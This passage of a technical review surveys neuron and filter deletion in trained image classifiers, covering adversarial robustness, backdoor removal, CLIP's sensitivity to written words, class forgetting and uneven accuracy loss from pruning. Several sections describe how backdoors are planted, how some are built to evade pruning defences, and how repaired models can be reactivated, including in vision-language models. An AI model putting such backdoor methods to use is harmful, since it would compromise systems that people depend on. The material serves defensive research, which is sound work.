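Output j is kept if at least one of the r draws picks it. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, where pⱼ is the probability that a single draw picks it. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 draws, an output of average size is kept 63% of the time, one five times as large is kept 99% of the time, and one a tenth as large is kept 10% of the time. The method sets the outputs that were not picked to zero and scales up the rest so that each output keeps the same value on average.

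Dhillon and colleagues reported that randomly removing neurons' outputs made a CIFAR-10 network more robust. They considered an attacker who knew about the defence but could not predict which outputs it would remove, so they had the attacker average gradients over many random draws.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, incorrect, random, or too large or small to be useful. It also reported breaking stochastic activation pruning. Dhillon, who helped design that defence, and Carlini, who helped attack it, later published a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). It explains that the attack had been tested on a faulty implementation of the defence, which did not average the network's output over many random passes.

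The original attack failed on the correct version, reaching its chosen label on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial images computed on the network without pruning, and these succeeded 70% of the time. An attack that ignored the defence worked better than one that targeted it directly, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

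They therefore combined the two approaches. At each step, the new method ran the image through the defended network to check the attack's progress, but took its gradients from the plain network. With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, this reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

So a defence that had withstood 10,000 steps of a direct attack gave almost no protection against a better attack. A fixed deletion such as Ghorbani and Zou's is easier to test, because it involves no randomness and the attacker can compute its gradients exactly. But a single failed attack would not show that it works.

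### Masking neurons for each image

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) present the method that comes closest to successful deletion without retraining. They first measured how attacks change neuron activity in a late layer of five CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, the neurons most important to the true class became about 33% less active on average, and those most important to the wrongly predicted class became about 33% more active. The other neurons changed by less than 1%.

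This helps explain why a fixed list of deletions is a poor defence. An attacker who wants a cat to pass for a dog increases the activation of neurons the network uses to recognise dogs. Deleting those neurons would hinder the attack, but it would also damage recognition of real dogs, and the attacker could still make the cat pass for a bird.

Kulkarni and Weng's method uses a different mask for each image. The network first classifies the image with a little random noise added. It then classifies the image again, masking every neuron in one layer except those most important to the class it chose the first time (50 are kept in the CIFAR networks). One of their two ways of ranking neurons is leave-one-out, which measures how removing each neuron affects the class's output score.

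They tested the method with nine attacks. Three of them, including AutoAttack, a standard series of strong attacks, ran directly on the defended network. The other six used images computed on the undefended network. An image counted as safe only if all nine attacks failed. The table shows robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network with 640 neurons in the masked layer.

| Neurons kept in the second pass | Noise in the first pass | AutoAttack alone | Worst of nine attacks |
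|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 56.15% | 56.12% |
| 50 at random for each class | Yes | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 50 most important to the class | No | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 most important to the class | Yes | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Masking without noise seems to gain more than two points under AutoAttack alone, but it gains nothing under the full set of attacks. This is probably because an image that fools the undefended network also fools the first pass, so the second pass keeps the wrong class's neurons. Adding noise presumably corrects some of these first guesses, and about half of the apparent gain then remains. Random masks gained nothing even with noise, so the choice of neurons matters.

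The surviving gains are small, ranging from about 0.6 to 3 points in the worst case across 11 networks and three datasets. On ImageNet, where Kulkarni and Weng used 5,000 test images, a gain of 0.84 points amounts to 42 images. All 11 networks had already been trained for robustness in some way, so the method only added a little to existing robustness.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deleted a fixed list of neurons from a trained classifier, left the other weights alone, and tested the result with strong adaptive attacks. Sun and colleagues' SHARPEN (2026) has a similar aim, but it tunes weights and was tested on images made before the repair. The central claim about Inception-v3 has therefore gone without a proper test since 2020, although one would be easy to run.

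### Choosing half of the connections

Deletion can produce real robustness if it is extensive enough. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes individual weights instead of whole neurons. It gives every weight an importance score, generates adversarial images against the network that would remain if the lowest-scoring weights were removed, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to reduce the error on those images. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights.

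A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Removing half of its connections, without changing the rest, raised its robust accuracy to 43.5%. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. A network of the same design reached 51.9% after adversarial training.

This is the strongest evidence that deletion alone can make a network more robust, but it does not support the idea that a few neurons are responsible for the vulnerability. The method decides separately whether to keep each of a very large number of connections and fits those decisions to the training data, so it is closer to training than to removing a few faulty parts. Sehwag and colleagues built on earlier work that found accurate classifiers inside networks with random weights by removing connections, and it would make little sense to blame a random network's mistakes on the connections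 that were removed.

Removing whole filters is much cruder. Sehwag and colleagues removed the half of the filters with the smallest weights from an adversarially trained network, and its robust accuracy fell from 51% to 34.7%. When they chose the filters by their own method instead, it fell only to 38.0%.

### Pruning during adversarial training

Removing neurons does less harm if the network can adjust during the removal. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) defines a feature's vulnerability as the average absolute difference between its value on an ordinary image and its value on the attacked version. This measures how far an attack moves a feature, whereas Suri and Evans's sensitivity measures how far the feature would have to move to change the network's answer.

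Their method learns which features to remove in the course of adversarial training. At each step, PGD attacks the network with its current features masked, and training then adjusts both the mask and the remaining weights to reduce the error on the attacked images. The attack is thus always up to date with the deletions. An optional extra term in the training objective penalises vulnerability directly. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255:

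| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.76% | 13.79% |
| Ordinary training with pruning | 92.91% | 14.30% |
| Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% |
| Adversarial training with pruning | 88.36% | 55.63% |
| Adversarial training with pruning and penalty | 88.18% | 56.21% |

In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, pruning added nearly six points to the robust accuracy of adversarial training without reducing clean accuracy. The full method's result hardly changed when the attack had 1,000 steps instead of 40. The tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy was much better than Ghorbani and Zou's, and the test was fairer, although it relied mainly on PGD and used less varied attacks than Kulkarni and Weng's.

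The second row shows that pruning alone barely improved robustness. That network had lost about three-quarters of its units but had never trained on adversarial images, and its robust accuracy was only half a point higher than the full network's. The timing of the pruning also mattered. When Madaan and colleagues pruned a network first and then trained it adversarially with the mask fixed, robustness improved only marginally over ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell.

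## Deleting neurons to remove backdoors and sensitivity to written labels

An attacker can compute a new small perturbation for every image and every edited network, but other attacks depend on a single recognisable cue. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, for example by adding a small coloured square to some pictures of one class. The network learns to associate the square, called the trigger, with that class, so it works normally on ordinary images but tends to choose that class when the trigger appears. A typographic attack doesn't require tampering with the training data. The attacker writes a misleading word on an object or an image, and a classifier that has learned to recognise text names the word instead of the object.

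### A planted blue square

Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a blue square to half of the training images of airplanes. The network correctly classified 89% of ordinary test images, but only 37% of the same images with the square added. To find the filters responsible, they used COAR scores on ten pairs of images, each pair showing one picture with and without the square. Deleting 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most one point.

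The edit also made the network's outputs for the same picture with and without the square much more alike, raising their correlation from 0.41 to 0.92.

The 84% includes only correct answers, so it is better evidence than a low attack success rate. But the backdoor was fairly weak. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images are airplanes, so a trigger that always worked would have reduced accuracy to about 10%, not 37%. The method also needs a lot of computation even though it used only ten pairs of images, since COAR scored a similar CIFAR-10 network by running it with 50,000 different random sets of filters deleted.

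### Misleading words in CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. It classifies an image by choosing the category whose short description matches it most closely. Learning from captions makes CLIP flexible, but also sensitive to words that appear in the image.

Shah and colleagues tested the ViT-B/16 version on 180 images of household objects, with and without misleading words such as "taxi" or "twitter". They chose 300 units, or 0.4% of the total, using 15 pairs of images with and without computer-generated words. The table gives accuracy on images they had not used to choose the units.

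| Words in the image | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Added by computer | 51% | 89% |
| Physically present in the photograph | 54% | 86% |

Accuracy without misleading words was 95%, no lower than before the deletion. The second row is the more impressive result because the deletion worked on real writing, even though the scores came only from artificial examples.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, reached almost the same result on these 180 photographs by a different route. They worked with attention heads, which move information between parts of an image, in a family of openly available CLIP models:

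1. Add words at a known position to 10,000 photographs, and measure how much of each head's attention to the image falls on the words.
2. Rank the heads by that share.
3. Delete heads in order, keeping a deletion only if it improves accuracy on images with misleading words.
4. Stop when ordinary accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

Deleting a head zeroes its contribution to the summary that CLIP uses for classification. In the smallest model, the procedure selected 8 of 144 heads.

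| Test of the smallest model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same 180 photographs | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 photographs with misleading notes | 56.3% | 68.3% |
| 110 photographs with misleading notes | 58.2% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet photographs with added words | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| The same ImageNet photographs without words | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Recognising written words | 55.5% | 25.0% |

The gain on the 180 photographs is much larger than on the other two sets of real attacks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found the same pattern when it suppressed features related to text instead of deleting heads. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on the 180 photographs, but only from 66% to 72% on the set of 1,000. Shah and colleagues' 86% may therefore overstate accuracy on real attacks in general.

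Hufe and colleagues also have good evidence that their chosen heads carry the misleading information. They varied how much attention the heads gave to the image, rather than deleting the heads. CLIP became more likely to name the written word when they increased this attention and more likely to name the object when they reduced it.

Across five model sizes, deletion reduced the recognition of written words by 8 to 30 percentage points, as the last row of the table shows. Sensitivity to written labels and the ability to read are largely the same thing, so removing one damages the other. The usual check on such a repair is accuracy on pictures without words, which cannot detect this loss.

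That may be acceptable in some applications. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, adding misleading words to the images reduced accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1% on one dataset. Deleting the heads raised it to 81.4% without reducing accuracy on images without words.

However, a simpler defence did better than deletion on the ImageNet photographs. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find words and blurred them before classification. With blurring, the smallest model's accuracy was 68.5%, slightly higher than with deletion. One of the larger models reached 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with deletion. Blurring takes extra computation for every image, whereas the neurons only need to be deleted once.

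Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, and argue that one is not feasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to choose a written word. But an attacker could try many words, sizes and positions on the edited model and keep whichever worked best. Their deletion protects only the summary used for classification. Systems that use CLIP's separate outputs for each patch of the image, as many chatbots that accept pictures do, could still receive the misleading text.

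### Why a single cue is easier to isolate

A backdoor trigger adds the same feature to every image it appears in and pushes the network towards the same answer, so the filters that detect it should matter for nearly all of those images. Misleading written labels vary more, but they all depend on the network's ability to recognise text.

Paired examples then rule out most other explanations. A filter that helps the network recognise fur will do so in both versions of a cat picture, so its two scores will differ little. Adversarial images also come in pairs, since each has an unaltered original, but the attacker computes a different perturbation for each one, so the filters that matter for one image may not matter for the next.

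Suppose a researcher has ten pairs, and each filter's COAR weights vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4. If one filter detects the trigger and has an average weight of −1 on triggered images and 0 on the originals, its t-statistic is

t = −1 / √(0.4²/10 + 0.4²/10) = −5.6.

Among 2,306 filters with no role in the fault, the most extreme value would be about −4 by chance, so this filter stands out. Suppose instead that an adversarial attack works through ten filters, one for each image. Each filter has a weight of −1 on one altered image and 0 on the other nine, apart from the same random variation. Each filter's average weight is then −0.1 and its t-statistic is about −0.5, which is indistinguishable from noise.

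Someone who plants a backdoor has to choose the trigger during training, before anyone repairs the network. Testing the repaired network on the original trigger is therefore a reasonable first test, unlike reusing old adversarial images. Defenders seldom know the trigger, though Shah and colleagues did because they had planted it.

### Pruning without knowing the trigger

Most earlier defences tried to find the backdoor's neurons using only clean images, or no images. Fine-Pruning (2018) assumes that a backdoor occupies otherwise unused neurons, so it deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP (2021), looks for neurons that can activate the backdoor when their weights change slightly. Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning, or CLP (2022), needs no data and deletes filters whose weights could greatly amplify a change in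 their input.

Like SHARPEN, other methods adjust the suspicious neurons instead of deleting them. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) estimated each neuron's causal effect on the fault, then searched for better weights for the neurons with the largest effects. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 98% to under 1%.

### Triggers that share neurons with normal features

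All of these pruning methods rely on some difference between the neurons that serve the backdoor and those that serve ordinary classification. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested four of them on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates for a simple patch and for two attacks, SIG and Narcissus, whose triggers are entangled with normal features.

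| Pruning method | Simple patch | SIG | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ANP | 0.2% | 12.0% | 97.5% |
| EP | 0.9% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| RNP | 0.7% | 71.9% | 99.5% |
| CLP | 6.1% | 99.7% | 52.8% |

Every method nearly eliminated the simple patch, but none came close to removing Narcissus. The best of them, CLP, also reduced clean accuracy from 91% to 73%.

SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, meaning the altered training images keep their correct labels. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) argues that this forces a network to learn the trigger with the neurons it already uses for normal images. It tested this on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Deleting the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell by four points never reliably reduced attack success.

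But Shah and colleagues' backdoor was also a clean-label attack, since the blue square appeared only on real airplanes, and deletion largely removed the backdoor. Correct labels alone therefore don't prevent deletion from working. Some filters may detect little besides the blue square, because normal pictures of airplanes contain nothing like it. COAR also scored the filters on triggered images, whereas the spiking study looked for neurons that were inactive on clean images.

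In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron by how much its output changed when a known backdoor trigger was added to an image, then deleted the highest-scoring neurons. For each of ten existing attacks, some cutoff removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy. They then designed an attack that spreads the backdoor over many ordinary neurons. Deleting the highest-scoring neurons in this case reduced accuracy on clean images, because the same neurons also helped classify those images. Against four standard pruning methods, which did not use the trigger, the new attack had an average success rate of about 92%.

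This attacker has to control the whole training process and supply the finished network, which requires more access than slipping altered pictures into a dataset. The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger, not how much it affects the answer. COAR or Shapley values might find a better set of neurons, but none of these studies tried them.

### Backdoors that return

A repaired network can also have a low attack success rate but still contain a backdoor that is easy to restore. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained repaired networks for five passes through 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger. Networks repaired with ANP regained about 82% attack success on average. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in networks that had never had one, so the repaired networks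 must have kept some of the original backdoor.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* repeated this test with more triggers and added an ideal repair, in which the defender knows the trigger and retrains the network on triggered images with correct labels. Each cell gives the attack success rate after the repair, then after the attempt to restore the backdoor.

| Trigger | Pruning with ANP | Retraining with the known trigger |
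|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 0.6% → 3.6% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
| Second picture blended in | 4.3% → 27.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Refool, a subtler trigger | 0.7% → 75.0% | 2.6% → 70.8% |
| Narcissus | 97.5% → 99.3% | 0.5% → 2.6% |
| Average of ten attacks | 17.1% → 51.4% | 0.4% → 10.0% |

The simple-patch backdoor barely returned after pruning. Shah and colleagues' blue square is the same kind of trigger, so their repair might also last, though it would need its own test. For most other triggers, retraining was far more durable than pruning. This weakens the case for targeted deletion, because a defender who has the paired examples that COAR needs could retrain on them instead. Deletion would still make sense for someone who has only a few pairs or lacks the means to retrain.

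Restoring a backdoor by retraining requires access to the network's weights. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor without altering the repaired network, by making small changes to images that contained the trigger. They designed these changes not to fool a network without a backdoor, so the changes are less likely to be ordinary adversarial perturbations.

The latest results suggest that individual neurons may be the wrong thing to delete. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models that describe images or answer questions about them. In one of the models, Qwen3-VL, every attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time after pruning with ANP or CLP.

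Yang and colleagues compared the weight changes from backdoored training with those from a few steps of clean training. Most changes ran in similar directions. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's inputs and can involve every neuron a little. A few directions appeared only in the backdoored model. Removing them reduced attack success to zero for all six backdoors in both models, usually with little loss of ordinary performance. The pruning methods had left in place at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along these directions.

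The repair also worked against an attacker who knew about it and trained the backdoor to resemble clean training, although the defender had to use a stricter threshold for suspicious directions. The repair requires the model's weights from before the suspect training. These are available when someone has adapted a public model, but usually not for a classifier trained from scratch, such as the CIFAR-10 networks above.

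## Deleting neurons to change accuracy on one class

Researchers have also deleted neurons to make a network fail on one class while still recognising the others. Shah and colleagues call this "forgetting" a class. It is a cleaner test of selectivity than removing a backdoor, because it is clear which predictions should change.

A trivial way to eliminate a classifier's accuracy on one class, such as "zebra", is to subtract a large number from that class's output score. The network would then never answer "zebra", and no other class would lose accuracy. The published experiments deleted only filters inside the network, which is harder. They show how far someone can damage the processing for one class without damaging the rest.

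### Four classes in Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou picked four ImageNet classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. For each, they scored Inception-v3's filters on class recall (per-class accuracy), using 25 images of the class for scoring and another 25 for testing. Before choosing which filters to delete, they excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy, or about 3,400 of the 17,216.

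Deleting the 40 highest-ranked remaining filters sharply lowered accuracy on the chosen class in all four cases, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Ten deletions lowered accuracy on carousel to 20%.

Some of the deleted filters were obviously related to their class. One of the zebra filters responded to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. Class-specific filters were more common in the later layers, unlike the filters that mattered most to overall accuracy.

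The exclusion helps to preserve overall accuracy because Ghorbani and Zou set aside the filters that matter most to it, leaving few whose deletion could hurt it. Without the exclusion, an edge detector in the first layer might rank near the top for zebras, because the network needs edges to recognise zebras and everything else.

The experiment shows that Inception-v3 has filters that strongly affect its accuracy on zebras but have little effect on its average accuracy. It doesn't show how much the network relies on these filters to recognise zebras, because it excluded the most widely shared filters from deletion.

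### Chain-link fence

Shah and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, without excluding any. They computed COAR scores on ten images of chain-link fences and 50 random ImageNet images, then deleted the filters that helped most on the fences relative to the random images. Deleting eight filters reduced accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the number of fence images the network recognised fell from 33 to 10.

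The reference images did little to protect accuracy on related classes. Fifty images can cover at most 50 of the 1,000 classes, so a given related class, such as "picket fence", had only about a 5% chance of being included. Shah and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on every class before and after the edit, and found a significant drop only for chain-link fence.

This is better evidence of selectivity than anything in the Inception-v3 experiment. It also makes general damage an unlikely explanation, because general damage tends to reduce accuracy most in classes that were already weak, and ImageNet classes far weaker than chain-link fence did not collapse. The comparison is still coarse. Each class has only 50 images, so losing two lowers its accuracy by four points, and a drop that size is hard to tell from chance among 1,000 classes.

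The edit also lowered accuracy on chain-link fence, but not average accuracy, on two altered versions of ImageNet, one of which consists of sketches. The eight filters therefore seem to respond to some feature of fences that also appears in drawings, and not just to a quirk of the photographs used for scoring.

Shah and colleagues repeated the edit for "folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver", deleting 15 filters each time. Accuracy on the chosen class again fell a long way. For these three classes, their only evidence that the rest of the network was unharmed is average accuracy, from which we can tell very little about similar ImageNet classes, such as rifles and rocking chairs.

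### What the average can and cannot show

Losing all accuracy on one of 1,000 equally sized classes lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The chain-link fence edit reduced the number of correct answers by only 23 out of 50,000, or 0.046 points. Sampling error in an accuracy measured on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, although comparing the same images before and after an edit is more precise. If ten related classes each lost 20 points, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, and it might not fall at all if other classes gained slightly.

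With fewer classes, a small change in average accuracy can reveal damage that looks negligible at first. Bau and colleagues trained VGG-16 to sort photographs into 365 types of scene, then deleted units from its last convolutional layer. The four units that mattered most to "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

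| Units deleted, of 512 | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Deleting 20 units nearly eliminated the classifier's ability to recognize ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. A 0.7-point drop in the average over 365 classes is a total loss of about 256 points, of which ski resort can account for at most 100. The other classes must therefore have lost roughly 150 points between them, for example 15 points in each of ten classes. These losses are unsurprising because snow, mountains and trees appear in many kinds of scene.

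Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class. Deleting the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The lists of important units have 7,300 entries in total, but the layer has only 512 units, so the average unit appears on about 14 lists. In this layer, at least, most classes must share important units with other classes. The ResNet-50 has enough filters for every ImageNet class to have eight of its own, which may partly explain why the fence edit was cleaner.

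### Measures that can detect damage to other classes

Several measures can reveal damage that the average hides.

| Measure | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Largest fall in accuracy among the other classes | One badly hurt neighbour |
| Number of classes that fall by more than a set amount | Moderate harm to several classes |
| Lowest accuracy of any class, tracked as k increases | The point at which some class collapses |
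| Precision for each class | Other labels absorbing the target's images |

The largest fall in accuracy among 1,000 classes will look bad by chance alone. Suppose an edit switches 5% of the images in every class between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. With 50 images per class, the standard deviation of each class's change is about three points, and the largest fall would be about ten points. Deleting random filters until the same share of answers changes would show how large a fall to expect.

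For the second measure, *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) counts a class as damaged if its accuracy falls by at least ten points and by more than twice its normal variation between separately trained networks. The drop must occur in at least three of five networks. A deletion study with only one network could estimate normal variation from random deletions instead.

The third comes from *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025), which plots the accuracy of the worst class at each stage of pruning and uses the area under the curve as the score. A network whose accuracy on one class collapses early gets a low score even if its average accuracy stays high. *Balancing Act* (2023) compares each group's change in accuracy with the changes in other groups, so a loss that all groups share equally does not count as uneven.

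Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct, and it can fall even when accuracy on every other class stays the same. Suppose the ResNet-50 labelled 50 images "picket fence" before the edit, 40 of them correctly, and after the edit also gave that label to the 23 chain-link fences it no longer recognised. Its accuracy on real picket fences would not change, but the label's precision would fall from 80% to 55%.

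Related classes are the most important ones to check for side effects. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, searched a vision transformer for small sets of internal nodes that could reproduce its decisions about one class when every other node was fixed at its mean. Across 100 ImageNet classes, these sets contained an average of 15% of the network's 74,160 nodes. Sets for related classes overlapped more than sets for unrelated ones. Although a few deletions may be enough to break a class, recognising it seems to involve thousands of nodes, many of which also help recognise related classes.

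### The dispute over class-selective neurons

The limits of average accuracy were also at the centre of an older dispute, about whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are important. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues measured this preference as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on zebras and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

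Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time and found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's overall error increased. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a digit classifier. In CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, meaning that deleting more selective filters tended to increase error less, though most of this effect came from the early layers. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could be misleading.

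*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reached the same conclusion about average accuracy, but also measured accuracy on each class. In a scene classifier, deleting a unit that detected beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Deleting a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over ten points when deleted. With 200 test images per class, by the same reasoning as before, chance alone would produce a largest fall of only about five points.

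Selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class well but the average damage poorly. The two papers are compatible because a large effect on two or three of 365 classes almost disappears in the average.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was specific to individual units by deleting random mixtures of units, and found that the damage was less concentrated on particular classes. Deleting the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas deleting random units made almost no difference. Training with dropout on the last convolutional layer lowered the network's accuracy by two points and spread class information across units, so class-specific deletion would probably work less well on a network trained that way.

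Researchers then asked whether networks need selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that deleting units from a trained network cannot settle this, so they penalised selectivity during training instead. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter in the first few passes through the training data. None of this contradicts the deletion results of Zhou and colleagues, because a network that could have learned without a waterfall detector may still depend on one it has learned to use.

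### How ordinary pruning shifts accuracy between classes

Pruning a network to make it smaller reduces accuracy much more on some classes than on others, even though it doesn't target any class. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

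| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

A class counted as changed if the p-value was 0.05 or less. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would pass that test by chance, so the 68 in the second row are weak evidence. The 170 in the third row are much stronger evidence, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Some of the changed classes gained accuracy, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. On CIFAR-10, only one class out of ten changed at 30% and 50% pruning, which could easily be chance.

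Some of the images that pruning affected had no clear right answer. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample of ImageNet images, including some on which pruning had changed the networks' most common answer. Among the images where the answer changed, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label and 59% showed several objects, compared with 9% and 40% of the others. A class can therefore lose measured accuracy partly because many of its photographs would also fit another label.

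Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, tried to explain why some groups lose more. Their network classified faces by ethnicity, so each group was also a class. As they removed more weights, accuracy on the largest group (White, 42% of the images) held steady or rose, while accuracy on the smallest (Others, 7%) fell steeply. They derived a limit on how much the error of a group a can increase:

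increase ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × ‖Δθ‖ + ½ λₐ × ‖Δθ‖² + smaller terms.

Δθ is the change in the weights, which is the same for every group. The gradient gₐ measures how fast the group's error changes as the weights start to change, and it tends to be large for small groups and for groups on which the network makes many mistakes. The curvature λₐ measures how sharply that error can bend upwards. It depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the network's confidence in a two-class decision. This product is 0.25 for a borderline image and about 0.01 for one classified with 99% confidence, so groups with many borderline images are more exposed to an increase in error. The formula gives only an upper limit and assumes a small change in the weights, so it cannot predict how much a group's error will rise after heavy pruning.

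Deleting filters can reduce one class's accuracy more than another's even when the filters served both classes equally. Suppose a deletion lowers the correct class's lead by one unit on every image. A class that usually leads by five units on its images would lose no accuracy, while a class that leads by half a unit would lose all of it. The deleted filters would then appear to belong to the second class.

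Pruning does not always cause uneven damage. Iofinova and colleagues (2023) found in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* that gradual pruning could remove 90–95% of the weights without significantly increasing any of their measures of bias. Where bias did increase, the network's outputs were also more uncertain, which is consistent with the role Tran and colleagues give to borderline images.

### Measurements from 2026

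*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that removing two layers from Whisper large, a speech recogniser, improved average performance but worsened it for the weakest group. Before pruning, the model's word error rate was already 13.7% for Asian speakers and 27.2% for Black speakers. Whether pruning increased a disparity also depended on the measure used. With eight layers removed, the gap in error rate between poorer and richer speakers grew from 5.9 to 7.2 points, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 1.36 to 1.24 because the richer speakers' error rate rose proportionally more.

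Zhang tested whether the damage to a class comes from the particular weights that pruning removes. Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights in one step, then restored some of them, either inside the set of nodes that the class relied on or elsewhere. Restoring weights inside the class's own set reversed most of the drop in the probability that the network gave to the right class, far more than restoring the same number in other classes' sets or among random nodes. The damage therefore depends partly on which weights a class loses, and borderline images don't fully explain it.

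In Biswas's study, by contrast, most of the damage to classes had a single cause that was unrelated to any particular class. The network sorted internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, then retraining briefly, reduced accuracy by 16 points and damaged 17 of the 34 classes. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. The pruned network still flagged attacks but often misidentified their type, and it raised twice as many false alarms.

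The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left 38 of them, which disconnected 46% of its filters from the input. Leaving all 192 unpruned limited the loss of macro-F1 to 0.013. Biswas also repaired a pruned network by recomputing the averages stored in its normalisation layers from unlabelled data, without changing any weights. This brought macro-F1 back to within 0.039 of the original.

The ResNet-50 in the chain-link fence experiment has the same kind of normalisation layers, and their stored averages date from before the deletion. Recomputing them would show whether the network needed the eight filters to recognise fences, or whether some of the lost accuracy came from averages that no longer matched the activations. Shah and colleagues do not report trying this.

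## Deleting neurons to raise accuracy on weak classes and groups

Deleting units easily lowers a network's accuracy, because the network needs many of them. Raising accuracy this way is harder, because it can work only if some units do more harm than good on the images in question. For example, a unit may respond to a background that is usually a helpful clue but points to the wrong answer for one group. Researchers have reported large accuracy gains from deletion in two-class classifiers, though a much simpler adjustment can sometimes produce the same gain there.

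### A gender classifier that mistook women for men

Ghorbani and Zou trained a SqueezeNet gender classifier on CelebA, then tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled this benchmark in *Gender Shades* because earlier face datasets contained few dark-skinned women, and they labelled each face by gender and skin tone. On these portraits, three commercial gender classifiers had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

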